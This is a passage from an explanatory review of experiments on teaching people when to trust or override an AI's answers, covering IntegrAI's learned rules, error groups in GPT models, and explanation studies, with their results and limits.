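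The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Workers who wrote correct rules averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for those who wrote incorrect ones. Workers who wrote correct rules may also have read the passages more carefully, so this difference does not prove that the rules helped. Overall, taught workers scored 58.2 and untaught workers 57.6. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the lessons, because untaught workers had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers during the test.

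Even workers with correct rules often failed to follow them. They averaged only 53.4 on the questions they let the AI answer. The AI answered 7 of the 15 test questions correctly and averaged 46.7, which is 7 ÷ 15 as a percentage, so its wrong answers must have scored about zero. This means that when workers with correct rules let the AI answer, it was wrong nearly as often as it was right.

### Rules written by a program

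Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, no longer relied on workers to write the rules. Their method, IntegrAI, works as follows:

1. The researchers record how people do a task on their own and when they choose to use the AI.
2. IntegrAI searches an embedding space for groups of examples on which people should use the AI more, or less, than they do.
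3. A language model describes each group, using 15 examples from inside it and five from outside.
4. IntegrAI finds an example outside the group that fits the description and one inside that doesn't, and the language model writes a better description. It can repeat this step several times.

For one group of road photographs, the first description was about motorways at night. The search then found a busy city street at night that also seemed to fit, so later versions added that the road was free of traffic.

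The researchers tested lessons based on these descriptions with two real models and 50 online workers per condition. In one task, workers decided whether a blurred photograph contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. During the task, some workers also saw IntegrAI's recommendations to use or ignore the AI.

| Condition | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, exam questions |
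|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a significant gain after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction (p = 0.042). They had no measurable effect on exam questions. Recommendations without lessons appeared to make people worse at exam questions, but the drop was not significant after correction (p = 0.10).

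For traffic lights, another group of workers practised on examples from slices found by Domino, without the written descriptions, and reached 80.4%. The difference between 82.6% and 80.4% is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.9 points, so the experiment does not show that written descriptions are better than practice on examples.

All participants, including those without lessons, first read a card that listed the AI's accuracy on several groups. The gain of 5.4 points is therefore the benefit of lessons for people who had already read the card. The experiment can't show whether the card itself helped.

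Parts of the card would have been hard to use. It listed the AI's accuracy as 86% for photographs with no traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four, but workers were trying to find out whether there was a traffic light. A group can help with a decision only if people can recognise its feature before they know the answer. The card also included such features, but the AI's accuracy for them was close to its overall accuracy of 78%. For example, it was 75% in daytime or overcast weather.

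### Experiments with language models

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had not helped with exam questions. They first looked for groups of questions that were worth teaching, using two measures:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all of the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

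Suppose a model makes 50 errors on a test, and a group of 30 questions includes 10 of them. The group's coverage is 10 ÷ 50 = 20%, and its error ratio is 10 wrong answers ÷ 20 right answers = 0.5. The researchers set a minimum error ratio of 0.5, so the model gets at least a third of the questions wrong in any group that qualifies.

On a collection of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model, had one, which covered 11.2%. One pattern is easier to remember than five, but a user who learned it perfectly would have no warning of almost 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

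The researchers then tested whether a program could find and name these groups. One method, which asks a language model directly what the failed questions have in common, came close to recovering them, but IntegrAI did not. Poor descriptions may therefore be one reason the lessons on exam questions failed.

They also ran an experiment with people, in which the effect of teaching depended on the measure. Teaching helped participants predict when the model would fail, but did not make them more accurate when they worked with it. People who know that an answer is probably wrong can't replace it with a better one if they can't solve the problem themselves. In the formula for the gain, the participants' alternative was no better than the AI. Outside an experiment, they might have used a calculator or asked a colleague, so the ability to predict failures could still be valuable.

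*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found the same difficulty when people saw a model's two most likely answers. When the model was wrong, 61% of participants still adopted its suggestion. Those who rejected the suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI that draws diagrams and was wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment did not include descriptions of where the AI fails, but it suggests that a company can't count on surprising mistakes, such as errors on easy tasks, to make users more cautious.

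### Compared with explanations of single answers

Experiments on explanations of single answers suggest what group descriptions would have to improve on. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked 1,200 online workers to identify three similar species of wild bee. The workers labelled ten pictures alone, then ten with an AI's help, then ten more alone. Some saw only the AI's answer, some also saw its confidence, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation.

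Seeing the AI's answers made workers more accurate, but adding explanations did not noticeably improve their accuracy further. Workers were also no better on the last ten pictures than on the first ten, so they had not learned to recognise the bees. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw only its answer agreed with it 47% of the time, compared with 69% for those whose explanations showed similar pictures from the training data and 45% for those whose explanations were based on TCAV.

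*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result for visual puzzles. People who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from 16.2% of its wrong answers. Those who saw the AI's estimated probability of being right recovered from 37.5% of its wrong answers. The differences between the kinds of support were not quite significant (p = 0.055).

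These experiments did not test group descriptions, so they can't show that descriptions work better. The closest comparison is in Mozannar and colleagues' first experiment, where 25 of 50 workers learned the right rules from lessons about groups and 14 of 50 learned them from lessons based on LIME.

### Who took part

The participants and the kind of AI differed between the main experiments on groups.

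| Experiment | Participants | AI | Source of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 15 students trained in machine learning | Real | Participants described slices |
| Cabrera and colleagues | 225 online workers | Simulated | Researchers chose groups |
| Bansal and colleagues | 25 online workers per condition | Simulated | Participants learned from experience |
| Mozannar and colleagues, passages | 150 online workers | Simulated | Participants wrote rules after lessons |
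| Mozannar and colleagues, traffic lights and exam questions | 50 online workers per condition | Real | A program wrote the rules |

The evidence that people can turn a slice into a true statement comes from participants with technical training, so it does not show that a nurse or a driver could do the same. They might do worse because they know less about models, or better because they know more about the cases.

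The evidence that people can use a description comes mostly from non-experts. Only the traffic-light and exam-question experiments in the table combined non-experts, a real model and automatically written descriptions, and only one of these two tasks showed a benefit. These participants may also be unusually good at following on-screen instructions. Cabrera and colleagues recruited workers who had completed more than 1,000 online tasks with an approval rate above 98%.

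None of the experiments in the table tested professionals in their own work. Cabrera and colleagues note that doctors or lawyers may notice an AI's failures more often, or pay less attention to descriptions. Mozannar and colleagues cite a study in which 21 pathologists said what they wanted to know about an AI before using it, but the study doesn't show whether that information improves their decisions.
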